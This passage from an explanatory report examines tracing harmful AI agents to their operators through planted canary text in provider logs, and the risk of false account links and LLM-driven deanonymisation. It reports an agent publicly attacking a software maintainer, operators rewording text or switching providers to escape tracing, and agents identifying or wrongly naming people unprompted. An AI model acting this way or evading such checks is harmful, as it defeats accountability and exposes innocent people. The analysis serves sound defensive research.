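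The agent's own explanations do not help much either. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with software maintainers until after the attack, which fits the operator's account. But in the same comment, it seemed to claim that it had deployed itself and written that guidance.

The messages between the operator and the agent would be the best evidence, but Shambaugh had only the agent's public activity. The agent's model providers may have logged the messages. However, the operator said the agent had switched between models from several providers so that no company could see everything it did. An investigator would first have to find out which provider the agent was using when it wrote the attack.

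## Can planted text lead a model provider to the responsible account?

A model provider's logs may contain the messages between MJ Rathbun and its operator, under a customer account that outsiders can't see. But outsiders can often get text of their choosing into those logs, because an agent that reads comments or web pages passes them to its model. Chocron and colleagues use this to plant canaries, content that a provider can search for in its logs.

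Reddit has already used planted text as evidence against the AI search company Perplexity. According to The Decoder, Reddit says it created a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and that the content appeared in Perplexity's results within hours. If so, Perplexity was probably copying from Google's results. Reddit could run that test alone because it suspected one company, but an investigator trying to find one customer among a provider's many needs the provider's help.

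### From a complaint to a list of sessions

The protocol has four steps. An authority, such as an investigator acting for the victim, carries out the first two.

1. **Plant.** The authority works out what the agent reads and draws up a list of signals that would look natural there. It picks k of them at random, keeps the choice secret, and puts them in text the agent will read, such as the victim's next reply.
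2. **Ask.** It notes when the agent read the text. It then sends each participating provider the k signals, a short time window around that moment, and a threshold, m.
3. **Search.** Each provider checks every session active in the window, a session being one conversation or task that an agent runs on the model. It counts how many of the k signals each session's input contains.
4. **Report.** The provider lists the sessions with at least m signals, highest counts first. It can then warn or suspend an account itself, or give the result to the authority for a legal process.

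The provider runs the search itself, so the authority never sees other customers' text. The authority also doesn't need to know in advance which provider the agent uses. That would have helped with MJ Rathbun, whose operator switched between several providers.

Planting text is easiest when the agent accepts messages. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority must guess where it will go next, such as the next name in a staff directory, and leave a canary there with a trigger that records when something reads it. If the guess is wrong, the agent won't read the canary, and a search for the canary won't find the agent.

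The provider may also correctly find the planted text in an innocent person's session. Other people's agents may read a canary on a public page, and a victim might paste the suspicious conversation into a chatbot to ask for advice. The authority can reduce this risk by showing the text only to the suspected agent, but a match still proves only that a session contained the text, not that the session caused the harm.

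### Exact text and meaning

The simplest canary is an exact piece of text, such as a random reference code or an unusual filename. One is enough (k = m = 1), because a long random code will almost never appear in an unrelated session. When the operator did not filter incoming text, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had put into conversations and the responses of practice websites.

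Web pages were less reliable, because agents often use software that extracts the useful text before the model reads it. The eight most durable kinds of visible canary each survived more than 60% of the time, even when a language model did the extraction.

Text that nobody planted can also serve as an exact-text canary, as long as the AI agent read it and it is unique within the time window. Investigators have already asked a provider to search for unique text. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known US federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. The suspected administrator of several child abuse websites had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared specific prompts and answers. The warrant asked OpenAI to identify the account behind those prompts and answers.

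Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely, because the account had to have entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific answers. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet, but its contents are not public, so outsiders don't know how the company searched or how well the search worked.

Exact text fails if anything rewrites it before it reaches the model. Speech recognition can mishear a code, and an agent may summarise old messages to save space. An operator who wants to avoid tracing can also have a program reword everything. The researchers therefore designed "semantic canaries", which are based on meaning. For conversations, they listed 30 habits of speech, such as using Latin phrases or citing a gut feeling as evidence. For web pages, they listed 28 kinds of content, including sports fixtures, charity appeals and login forms. A classifier, a program trained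 to recognise these signals, checks each session.

The researchers removed very rare signals, which an operator could spot easily, and very common ones, which would be poor evidence. Each remaining signal is still fairly common, so a match depends on finding several of the chosen signals together. The provider can require only m of the k chosen signals, such as four of five, so that it can still find the agent if one disappears.

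### How well the search worked

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries of meaning in three settings. In the hacking exercises, an agent tried to break into 15 practice websites built for the study. All the figures below are for five planted signals.

| | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the marked examples | 180,000 synthetic conversations | 10,000 real pages, with signals added | 28 attempts by the agent |
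| Unmarked examples | 180,000 | About 200,000 | 150 |
| Signals required | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Recall | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |
| Recall after general rewording | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Recall after targeted rewriting | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |

The similar recall figures in the fourth row rest on very different amounts of evidence. In the hacking exercises, the 96.4% recall is 27 of 28 attempts. The 3.6% false-positive rate is about five of 150 sessions, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that. The researchers also discarded a marked page if their detector found none of its planted signals, which may have raised recall. They disclose that they chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed.

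The conversation test was much larger, but a small language model wrote both sides of every conversation and then added the signals. Real victims' writing may vary more, and scam conversations may not resemble the everyday requests for help in the test.

For web pages and hacking exercises, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones. A classifier has more chances to find a signal in a longer text, so some of the recall may be due to length. The researchers did not compare marked and unmarked texts of equal length, which could have separated the effect of length from that of the marking.

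The web test also scored pages individually, while a browsing agent may read dozens in one session. Each extra page is another chance for an innocent session to contain the chosen signals, so the false-positive rate for whole sessions could be well above 10.6%.

### What altering the text costs the operator

General rewording had little effect on web pages, because a page tends to show its purpose in the title, menu and body text. It had a larger effect in conversations, where each signal was in a single message. An operator who knew the full list of candidate signals and rewrote those specifically could reduce recall in conversations to 19.2%, even without knowing which five signals the authority had chosen.

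Planting more signals helps only partly. With nine signals and a threshold of four, recall in conversations was 99.4% without rewriting and 47% with rewriting.

Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion also harms the agent, because the signals are part of the information it needs. A scam agent, for example, will be less convincing if it gets its victim's name or bank balance wrong. In conversations with nine signals, targeted rewriting made messages 2.1 times as long and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers.

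In the hacking exercises, rewriting cut the share of challenges that the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six signals, and from 31% to 9% with seven. But the test showed no such drop with five signals, the setting in the table, where recall had fallen to 71.4%. There the agent solved 25% with rewriting (seven attempts) and 21% without it (six). The argument that evasion makes the agent less effective is plausible, but these tests are too small to show by how much.

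An operator could instead make the agent ignore any text that contains many of the candidate signals. At the strict thresholds the researchers tested, the agent would also ignore 84% of unmarked conversations and 46% of unmarked web pages. Few businesses could accept that, but a spammer who contacts thousands of people might accept losing most of the replies.

### An example with 10,000 sessions

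Suppose an agent reads a marked web page while 10,000 innocent sessions are active at the same provider. The table applies the rates from the web test to those sessions. The last two columns assume that the authority later plants a new random set of signals while the same accounts are active, and that errors in the two searches are independent.

| Signals required | Chance of finding the agent | Innocent sessions listed | Chance of finding it both times | Innocent accounts on both lists |
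|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 1,060 | 93.9% | 112 |
| 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 200 | 74.5% | 4 |
| 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 23 | 58.8% | 0.05 |

Under the four-of-five rule, the provider would almost certainly list the agent's session, along with about 1,060 others. Ranking them would only partly narrow the list, because about 200 innocent sessions would contain all five signals and tie for first place.

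The six-of-seven rule produces a list short enough for staff to read, but there is a 23% chance that the agent is missing from it, and staff couldn't tell this from the list. Even if the authority is sure that the agent uses this provider, a session picked from the list has only about a 3% chance of being the right one. The list is a good starting point for a review, which is how the researchers describe it, but it would not justify suspending all the listed accounts.

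Staff could narrow the list by searching for the session that produced the agent's messages, which the victim normally still has. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposed a similar search of stored outputs to detect AI-written text. If the agent sent its model's words unchanged, the provider might not need a canary. A canary is more useful if the operator rewords outgoing messages, or if the agent mostly clicks and runs commands, leaving little text behind.

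### Why a second planting may help less than it seems

If errors were independent and the authority planted text a second time, an innocent account would appear on both lists in only about one investigation in 19 under the six-of-seven rule. Recall would be lower, however, because the agent would have to match twice.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some sessions contain far more of the candidate signals than others. Suppose an innocent session contains six of the 28 web signals. If the authority picks five of the 28 at random, the session has a 0.3% chance of containing at least four of them. For an innocent session that contains 20, the chance is 55%.

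Suppose 1,870 of the 10,000 innocent sessions contain 20 signals and the rest contain six. The first search would wrongly list about 1,060 sessions, as in the table. If the accounts behind those sessions are still doing similar work during the second search, about 570 would appear on both lists, instead of the 112 expected if the two searches' matches were independent. An account that runs a busy web crawler could match repeatedly.

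The authority could reduce this problem by asking the provider to search again for sets of signals that the authority never planted. An account that matches those just as often probably matches because it reads so much. Misses can also repeat. If an agent's software removes most of each page before the model reads it, a second canary may disappear for the same reason as the first.

### How watermarks differ

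A watermark is also a detectable signal in text, but the provider adds it to its model's output. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words, or parts of words, into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favours green ones. Anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more green words than expected by chance.

*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) explains that a provider can control the false-positive rate precisely if it keeps the watermark key secret. This is an advantage over canaries based on meaning, whose error rates depend on what innocent customers are reading. But even simple rewording by another language model can erase most of the watermark.

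Most watermarks also can't identify an account. *DERMARK* (2025) notes that they usually show only whether a particular model wrote a text, so every customer of that model receives the same mark. Model fingerprints have the same limitation.

The usual watermark designs can at best identify the model that produced a text, not the account. Chocron and colleagues say this of watermarking in general, but *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes a watermark that can identify individual users. One of its examples is a romance-scam bot whose messages would reveal the ChatGPT account behind it.

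To distinguish 180 million users, a watermark has to encode a 28-bit number, while an ordinary watermark only has to show whether text is AI-written. Cohen and colleagues can therefore detect AI writing in a short excerpt but need a longer one to identify the user. Editing can also damage the hidden number, and *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) advises against relying on a watermark alone in high-stakes cases.

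A provider would have to put identifying marks in every customer's text before anyone complained, whereas an authority plants a canary only after an incident. Han and Hashimoto report that a watermark Anthropic deployed in 2026 led to accusations of surveillance. They propose a deliberately weak watermark for estimating how much of a large collection is AI-written. At one of the settings they tested, checking a single text for the watermark could change the odds that a model wrote it by a factor of at most 2.7, which is far too little to trace a message.

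### When the provider has nothing to search

The canary protocol works only if the agent's model calls reach a provider, and even then it may lead only to a reseller or to someone whose key was stolen. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

The provider must also have kept the text. OpenAI normally keeps prompts and answers sent through its API, which most agents would use, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content left out of those logs. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for its most capable models, but eligible customers can get a temporary exemption.

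Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that it needs data logs to detect attacks that span multiple requests. Many business customers objected to the logging for privacy reasons, and OpenAI and Anthropic are now introducing systems that can leave the text in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that would report the type and severity of a suspected problem to the company without showing staff the text.

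If such a customer's agent harmed somebody, the operator might hold the only copy of the evidence. An automated check could in principle also look for a canary, but neither company describes one that does. A careless business is more likely to benefit from this gap than an anonymous scammer, because customers need approval to have their text left out of the logs.

Existing legal procedures don't fit the protocol well either. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but the authority is still trying to find out which account is responsible. The ChatGPT warrant suggests that unique text can sometimes meet this requirement, but five common habits of speech that match hundreds of accounts almost certainly would not.

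The authority also has to trust the provider's answer. A provider could search carelessly, or be the operator itself, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face intrusion. An investigator could open an ordinary account, submit a canary and see whether the provider finds it. This test would expose a careless search, but not a provider hiding one customer.

Finally, planted text works only if the agent later reads it. The DseWiki agents made their last known edits on July 2, two months before the four researchers published their findings, so by then nobody could have planted anything for them to read. The posts they had already read on the wiki could have served as exact-text canaries. But if the operator had been an ordinary API customer whose logs were kept for 30 days, the provider would probably have deleted the matching text by early August.

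## How often will a search across many accounts accuse the wrong one?

A model provider that searches 10,000 sessions for planted text makes 10,000 comparisons. An investigator who looks for shared owners among 10,000 accounts makes almost 50 million, because any two accounts could share an owner. At that scale, even a very low error rate produces many false links.

Suppose a search covers 10,000 accounts. One hundred operators each run a farm of 20 accounts, and the other 8,000 accounts belong to 8,000 different people. The accounts form 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. Each farm contains 190 pairs, so 19,000 pairs have a shared owner. A method with 90% recall finds 17,100 of them. If it also links one in every 10,000 pairs that have different owners, it makes about 5,000 false links, and its precision is about 77%.

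The same method does much worse on a larger site with the same share of farms:

| Accounts | Farms | True links found | False links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 17,100 | 5,000 | 77% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 34,200 | 20,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 171,000 | 500,000 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.7 million | 50 million | 3% |

Doubling the number of accounts doubles the true links but quadruples the false ones. The false-positive rate doesn't reflect this, since it is one in 10,000 in every row. For this reason, *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) warns that the rate gives too optimistic a picture of large databases. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) likewise argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for software that watches networks for break-ins.

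### How false links merge groups

Investigators usually want groups of accounts, so they have to turn links into clusters. The simplest rule, transitive closure, puts A, B and C into one cluster if the method links A to B and B to C.

Each link has two ends, so 5,000 false links among 10,000 accounts average one per account. This is a critical value for a network with random links. Groups of linked accounts stay small until the average exceeds it, and then a single "giant component" contains a large share of the network.

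The example is well past that point because a false link to any farm account also brings in the farm's other 19. If the false links fall at random, one cluster will contain all 100 farms and about 3,300 innocent people's accounts. An investigator who attributed that cluster to one operator would be wrong about the number of operators, and 62% of the accused accounts would belong to innocent people, even though 77% of the links were correct.

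Similar failures occur in record linkage, which identifies database records that describe the same person or thing. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) tested transitive closure, which links any two records that are connected by a chain of links. On five million records, it reduced the F1 score from 0.667 to 0.002. On a small set of bibliographic records, where 99% of the original links were correct, it raised the score from 0.321 to 0.885 by connecting records that the original method had not linked directly.

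Records with little information cause many of these mergers. Pavani and colleagues give the example of a restaurant record that contains only the name "Sakura Sushi". There are restaurants of that name in Portland and Seattle, and the record conflicts with neither, so it links the two. A new account with one short post could link two groups of accounts in the same way.

A trial on a small sample may not reveal how often a larger search will match the wrong accounts. In *Performance Bounds for Pairwise Entity Resolution*, Barnes, Miller and Dubrawski (2015) tuned a matching method on 100 records and got almost perfect results on a test of similar size. As they added more records, precision fell until the method merged the whole dataset into one entity. Different settings would have worked almost perfectly on the larger dataset, so an investigator should choose the threshold for the population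 being searched.

### Reducing the false links

A stricter threshold can miss most true links and still connect nearly all the farm accounts. Suppose it cuts false links to one per million pairs but finds only 30% of the true ones. The search would make about 50 false links, and about 16 of them would attach an innocent account to a farm. Transitive closure would still connect all but two or three of the 2,000 farm accounts, because each has 19 chances to link to another member. This assumes that the misses are random. If an operator runs half of a farm with different software, the method may miss every link between the halves. On a site with a million accounts, even the stricter threshold would give each account about one false link on average.

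Investigators can also require links to at least two members of a group before adding an account to it. At the original error rate, about 1,450 innocent accounts would have a false link to a farm, but only one or two would have links to two members of the same farm by chance. Real errors are less random, because someone who resembles one farm account by following the same sports club may resemble all 20 accounts in that farm.

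Cluster-splitting methods look for groups that only a few links hold together. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) compared ten such methods with transitive closure. The best removed 66% of the avoidable error on a synthetic dataset of 50,000 records, and 37% on 6.9 million real records from South Africa's HIV laboratory tests. On the real records, it helped mostly by finding missed matches, which fell by 58%, while wrong matches fell by only 17.5%. These methods are good at separating two dense groups joined by one weak link. An innocent account whose only link is to a farm is harder to separate, because it has no other group to belong to.

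Pavani and colleagues added a check before merging two groups. Their software compares up to three representatives from each group and does not merge them if any pair conflicts, such as two restaurants with different phone numbers. On the five million records, this brought the F1 score back to 0.667. Copying this rule in a search for account farms would be risky because a farm's operator, unlike a restaurant, has a reason to invent a second phone number.

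Human reviewers can catch errors if they have evidence the software did not use, such as payment records. If they see only the similarities that produced the link, they may just agree with it. Large searches also give reviewers harder cases, because the best match is the closest of thousands. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) cites the case of Brandon Mayfield, whom investigators wrongly accused over the 2004 Madrid train bombing. One cause was a fingerprint database so large that it contained an unusually similar print from the wrong person.

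### How much is a match worth?

Forensic scientists measure the strength of a match with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if two samples have the same source divided by its probability if they have different sources. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) explains it with two urns, the first containing 99 red balls and one green, the second 99 green and one red. Someone draws a red ball without saying which urn it came from. The chance of drawing red is 99% from the first urn and 1% from the second, so the likelihood ratio is 99.

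To find the odds that two accounts share an owner, an investigator multiplies the likelihood ratio by the prior odds (the odds before considering the match). A link in the example has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,000, but pairs with different owners outnumber pairs with the same owner by about 2,630 to 1. The odds of a shared owner after the match are therefore 9,000 ÷ 2,630, or about 3.4 to 1, which is the same 77% as before. Concluding from the one-in-10,000 error rate that the link is 99.99% certain is the prosecutor's fallacy.

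The same link would be excellent evidence if an investigator already had good reason to suspect two particular accounts. If a leaked document had made it 50% likely that the accounts shared an owner, the link would raise the odds to 9,000 to 1.

Statisticians have argued for decades about how a database search affects the strength of DNA evidence. According to *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021), a US National Research Council committee recommended in 1996 that experts divide the likelihood ratio by the size of the database. Most Bayesian statisticians reply that the search doesn't weaken the evidence.

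*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) argues that each side is right under different conditions. A standard DNA profile matches an unrelated person about once in a trillion comparisons, so a search of a million profiles will almost never produce a false match. Account matching is much less exact. If it falsely links one pair in 10,000, comparing a single suspect's account with 10,000 innocent ones would produce about one false link.

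Investigators can also search too many traits for matches. Pollanen imagines a system that checks 1,000 traits, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 traits chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. An investigator who compares two accounts in hundreds of ways and reports only the 15 matches can make an ordinary coincidence look impossible.

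### When two matches have the same cause

Suppose the links in the example came from unusual phrases, and an investigator now finds that two linked accounts have the same time-zone setting. If 80% of pairs from one farm share this setting and 10% of other pairs do, the likelihood ratio is 8.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that multiplying the two ratios is exact if the signals are independent both among pairs of accounts with the same owner and among pairs with different owners. In that case, the combined ratio is 9,000 × 8 = 72,000, and the odds rise from 3.4:1 to about 27:1.

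Next, the investigator finds that the accounts post at the same hours. Again, suppose this is true of 80% of farm pairs and 10% of other pairs. Multiplying the odds by another 8 would give 219 to 1, but that would count much of the same evidence twice, because people in the same time zone tend to be awake at the same hours.

Suppose that among pairs with the same time zone, 95% of farm pairs and 76% of other pairs also share posting hours. The match in posting hours then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 ÷ 0.76, or 1.25, and the correct odds are 34 to 1 that the link is real. The chance that the link is false is about 1 in 35, whereas treating the two matches as independent would have given 1 in 220.

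*A defense of Columbo* (2010) notes that the product rule doesn't hold for evidence that isn't independent. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) recommends evaluating related evidence together to avoid counting it twice. So an investigator would need to know how often innocent pairs show the whole combination of traits.

AI agents make this problem worse because two customers of the same agent service may have agents with similar writing, identical browser properties and the same pauses between actions. The service explains all three similarities, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence for a shared operator.

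Watching the same habit for longer may not help much either. Pollanen roughly estimates that a year of daily observations provides only about as much information as six independent ones if a person's behaviour stays correlated for about a month.

### What a credible test needs

Forensic researchers have begun to calculate likelihood ratios for online behaviour. In *Likelihood ratios for categorical count data with applications in digital forensics*, Longjohn, Smyth and Stern (2022) compared counts of events, such as how often someone opens each app on a phone. They concluded that the method needs more work before practical use, partly because it assumes each event is independent of the last.

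*Analyzing user-event data using score-based likelihood ratios with marked point processes* (Galbraith and Smyth, 2017) used a week of computer logs from 28 people and found that its scores distinguished well between logs from the same person and logs from different people. But 28 people form only 378 pairs. Even a method that made no errors on 378 independent pairs could have an underlying false-positive rate of almost 0.8%. At that rate, comparing every pair of the 10,000 accounts would produce about 400,000 false links.

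The cases in a test should also be independent of the method being tested. Studies of bitcoin wallets have failed to ensure this by using labels from a website that groups addresses with the co-spend rule. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) examined another problem at PatentsView, which identifies US patents that belong to the same inventor. Testers normally check such software on a sample of inventors, but a small sample leaves out most of the people with similar names. In an experiment where the true precision was 52%, this kind of test usually gave a figure close to 100%.

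Binette and colleagues corrected for the sampling and estimated PatentsView's precision at 79% to 91%. They say some of these figures may still be slightly high, because staff started from the software's own clusters and assumed a cluster was correct if they found no error. A test of methods for detecting account farms could avoid this problem by recruiting some people to run farms and others to use single accounts, then hiding the list of who controls which accounts from whoever runs the method.

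The test should include only operators that the method has not seen in training. Pavani and colleagues divided their data this way, so that no restaurant or person had records in both the training and test data. If a tester puts ten accounts from a farm in the training data and ten from the same farm in the test, the method can succeed by memorising that farm's habits.

Tests should also let operators adapt. Record-linkage datasets mostly contain accidental errors, such as spelling mistakes and missing details. A better test would give a second team a description of the method and let it change its accounts' behaviour in response. That team should also try to frame innocent users by copying their phrases and posting hours, since a method that catches every farm could still be easy to use to frame someone.

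Testers should report how many accused people are innocent, as well as how many links are wrong. Counting pairs gives large clusters too much weight. Lauren and colleagues note that 100 records in one cluster form 4,950 pairs, while the same records in 50 clusters of two form 50. They instead compare each record with one reference record from its cluster, so a misplaced record counts once whatever the cluster's size.

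The report should include cases that the method could not decide. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) criticised a study in which handwriting examiners wrongly matched samples from different writers in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. That total included 547 inconclusive answers, and without them the error rate was 3.6%. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan, 2022) finds that ignoring questions examiners leave unanswered probably also makes error rates look too low. An account-linking method could likewise appear more accurate by declining to judge the hardest accounts.

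## What does tracing agents cost in privacy?

Methods for linking accounts to one owner work whether that owner runs an agent or writes the posts themselves, and an investigator often can't tell in advance which is the case. People have good reasons to keep accounts apart. Someone may discuss an illness under one name and their job under another, or criticise a government that imprisons its critics. If tracing improves, these people lose protection along with the operators of harmful agents.

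Most pseudonyms used to be safe because nobody would spend hours investigating an ordinary person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether language models have removed that protection.

### How a language model matches accounts

Their method looks for a person's account or profile among a large set of candidates, in four steps:

1. Extract. A model reads everything the person posted and lists details that could identify them, such as a city, a profession or a hobby.
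2. Search. Software converts each list into numbers that represent its meaning and picks the closest candidates, between 15 and 100 depending on the test.
3. Reason. A stronger model compares these candidates with the target and chooses one or none.
4. Calibrate. A model scores its confidence in each match, or ranks the matches by comparing them in pairs. The attacker keeps only those above a threshold.

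The researchers compared this with an older method that counts shared traits and gives rare ones more weight. That method was adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymised Netflix ratings.

| Task | Candidates | Recall of the older method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's account on Hacker News, a technology forum | 89,000 | 0.1% | 54% | 45% |
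| Match a Reddit user's posts in a general film forum with their posts in specialist ones | 9,781 | About 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier comments with their later ones | 10,000 | About 0% | 68% | About 33% |

The paper reports 45% for the Hacker News task at 99% precision in one analysis and 33% in another. Both figures are far higher than the older method's.

Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent summaries of 338 Hacker News users' posts and let it search the open web for their real names. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying this on 10,000 critics of a government would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

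Larger sites make matching harder, but only gradually. In the Hacker News task, recall at 90% precision fell by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in candidates. If that trend continued to a million candidates, recall would be about 45% for Hacker News and about 35% for the split Reddit accounts. The researchers attach large margins of error to the Reddit figure, since it extends a line fitted to pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates.

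### Were the tests too easy?

The researchers needed people whose identities they already knew, so they chose Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model removed the users' names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, but kept employers, universities, interests and the names of colleagues. These users had little reason to hide such details, which someone who needs a pseudonym may avoid mentioning.

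The split Reddit test divided one account's history in two and discarded a year of comments from the middle, leaving at least 100 comments in each half. Both halves came from someone writing under one name, often in the same forums, whereas a person with a secret second account would probably change subjects. The film test separated the two sets of posts by forum, and recall was much lower. But it also gave the method only film reviews, so it doesn't show how well the method would find a real second account. Users who had discussed ten or more of the same films in both places were much easier to match (48%) than those with one film in common (3%).

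Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should hold for real accounts. Their boldest estimate, which depends heavily on that rate, is that even if only one target in 10,000 has a match, the method without its final ranking step could still find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. That precision would allow roughly one false match per million targets without a match, but they tested only 5,000 such targets. A method that made no errors on 5,000 targets could still have a true error rate of 6 in 10,000, and at that rate more than 98% of its matches would be wrong.

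The split Reddit test also left out likely bots, so it doesn't measure how well the method links agents. An agent may have no home town, children or old job to mention, so the method may be better at exposing people than at exposing the agents investigators want to find.

### What later studies found

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) have since confirmed the basic result in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, which repeated the Netflix attack with 1,000 users. Given two film ratings with deliberate errors, GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for the classical method and 53% for Claude 4.5. The classical method therefore works reasonably well on tidy data and fails mainly on ordinary writing.

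Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes identify people without being asked to. In a set of invented cases, Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to a named person in 16 of 20 cases while doing an ordinary analysis task. An investigator who asks an agent only whether two accounts match may also get the owner's name.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) gives the best reason to be cautious about the headline figures. Wen and Li tried to identify all 1,250 people in a public set of anonymised interviews about AI at work, and verified 43 matches (3.4%). Lermen and colleagues had identified 9 of 33 people from the same collection, but had selected scientists who described their past research. Wen and Li's count may be too low, because they used a small model for at least part of the search and could confirm only matches with enough public evidence.

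They then generated 822 interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The five best setups identified 47 to 48% of the people. Like the Hacker News users, these people had already published a lot about themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how often the setups could identify careful people.

### Unmasking people who need a pseudonym

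A correct match can seriously harm someone who has done nothing wrong. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026), a December study by some of the same researchers, found that AI agents answered intrusive questions about volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. The agents sometimes found home addresses, hidden relatives and evidence of affairs. Of the 89 volunteers who read the files about themselves, 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

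A wrong match harms an uninvolved person. In Wen and Li's tests, the correct name sometimes appeared in the search results but the agent settled on another answer. In 82% of those cases, it named a specific wrong person. If an investigator were looking for the operator of an abusive agent, the wrongly named person would face the accusation.

Even a justified investigation can expose bystanders. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) studied OpenAI's agents on DseWiki using a log of more than five million requests, which also covers the wiki's ordinary visitors. Lütje does not republish the raw log, and reports in the ethics statement that an earlier disclosure of a contact's name and a residential address range was corrected.

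Agents can also lead people to their owners. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) describes a dataset of 181,946 agents, 97% of which displayed an account name from the social network X. Researchers who wanted to interview owners followed these names and, using only text that people had chosen to publish, found a usable email address for 58 of 1,494 agents. A stalker could use the same method to find an owner.

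### Keeping prompts and logs for longer

A model provider can find the account behind an agent only if it still has the agent's prompts. Keeping prompts longer helps the provider trace agents when complaints arrive late, but it also means keeping the prompts of every other customer, including people who ask a chatbot about a divorce or a diagnosis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that in a lawsuit the company "could be required to produce" such conversations.

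Some people send their prompts through a relay service that removes their name and network address. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider could still identify them by comparing the anonymous prompts with older conversations from known accounts. The researchers set the method to wrongly match no more than 10% of people who had no known account. It then identified 50 to 75% of programmers in at least one conversation, and up to 10% of general users.

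The programmers' result comes from only about 30 people, who may have kept returning to the same projects. The general users' result is more useful for estimating errors. If a relay had 1,000 users with known accounts and 1,000 without, the provider would correctly identify about 100 of the first group and wrongly match about 100 of the second group to other people's accounts. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style made little difference.

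An investigator could use the same technique to separate the customers of a reseller that pools thousands of accounts. The provider would need old conversations to compare, so better tracing through resellers gives it a reason to keep everyone's conversations.

### Asking everyone for identity documents

A site that collects identity documents holds a list connecting pseudonyms to names. An attacker who steals the list can look up who each user is without needing a language model to guess, and a court can order the site to hand the list over.

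Laws unrelated to agents can also lead websites to demand documents from users. In June 2026, Joe Mullin argued on Techdirt's *anonymity* page that the KIDS Act, a package of US bills on children's safety, would push websites to check every user's age. He expected many companies to apply strict checks across their whole platforms to reduce their legal risk.

It is doubtful that identity checks would help much with tracing, because honest users would supply their own documents while a determined operator could pay someone else to pass the check. Systems that prove someone is a unique person without revealing a name might intrude less on privacy, but they also wouldn't show whether that person had handed the account to an agent.

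### Treating people as bots

Some people are more likely than others to be mistaken for AI. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) lists the known population biases of AI-text detectors as a limitation, citing a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues which found that detectors often labelled essays by non-native English writers as AI-written. A forum that removed accounts on such evidence would silence some people because they write in a second language.

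Tests of browser behaviour could mistake some people for agents. Some agents can be detected because they fill in a whole text field at once, but dictation software can also enter a whole sentence at once, and a blind person who uses a screen reader may not move the pointer at all. Wang and colleagues' method scored perfectly in a test on students, but that doesn't show how often it would flag such people. A VPN or a hostel's network causes a different problem because it can put hundreds of strangers behind one IP address.

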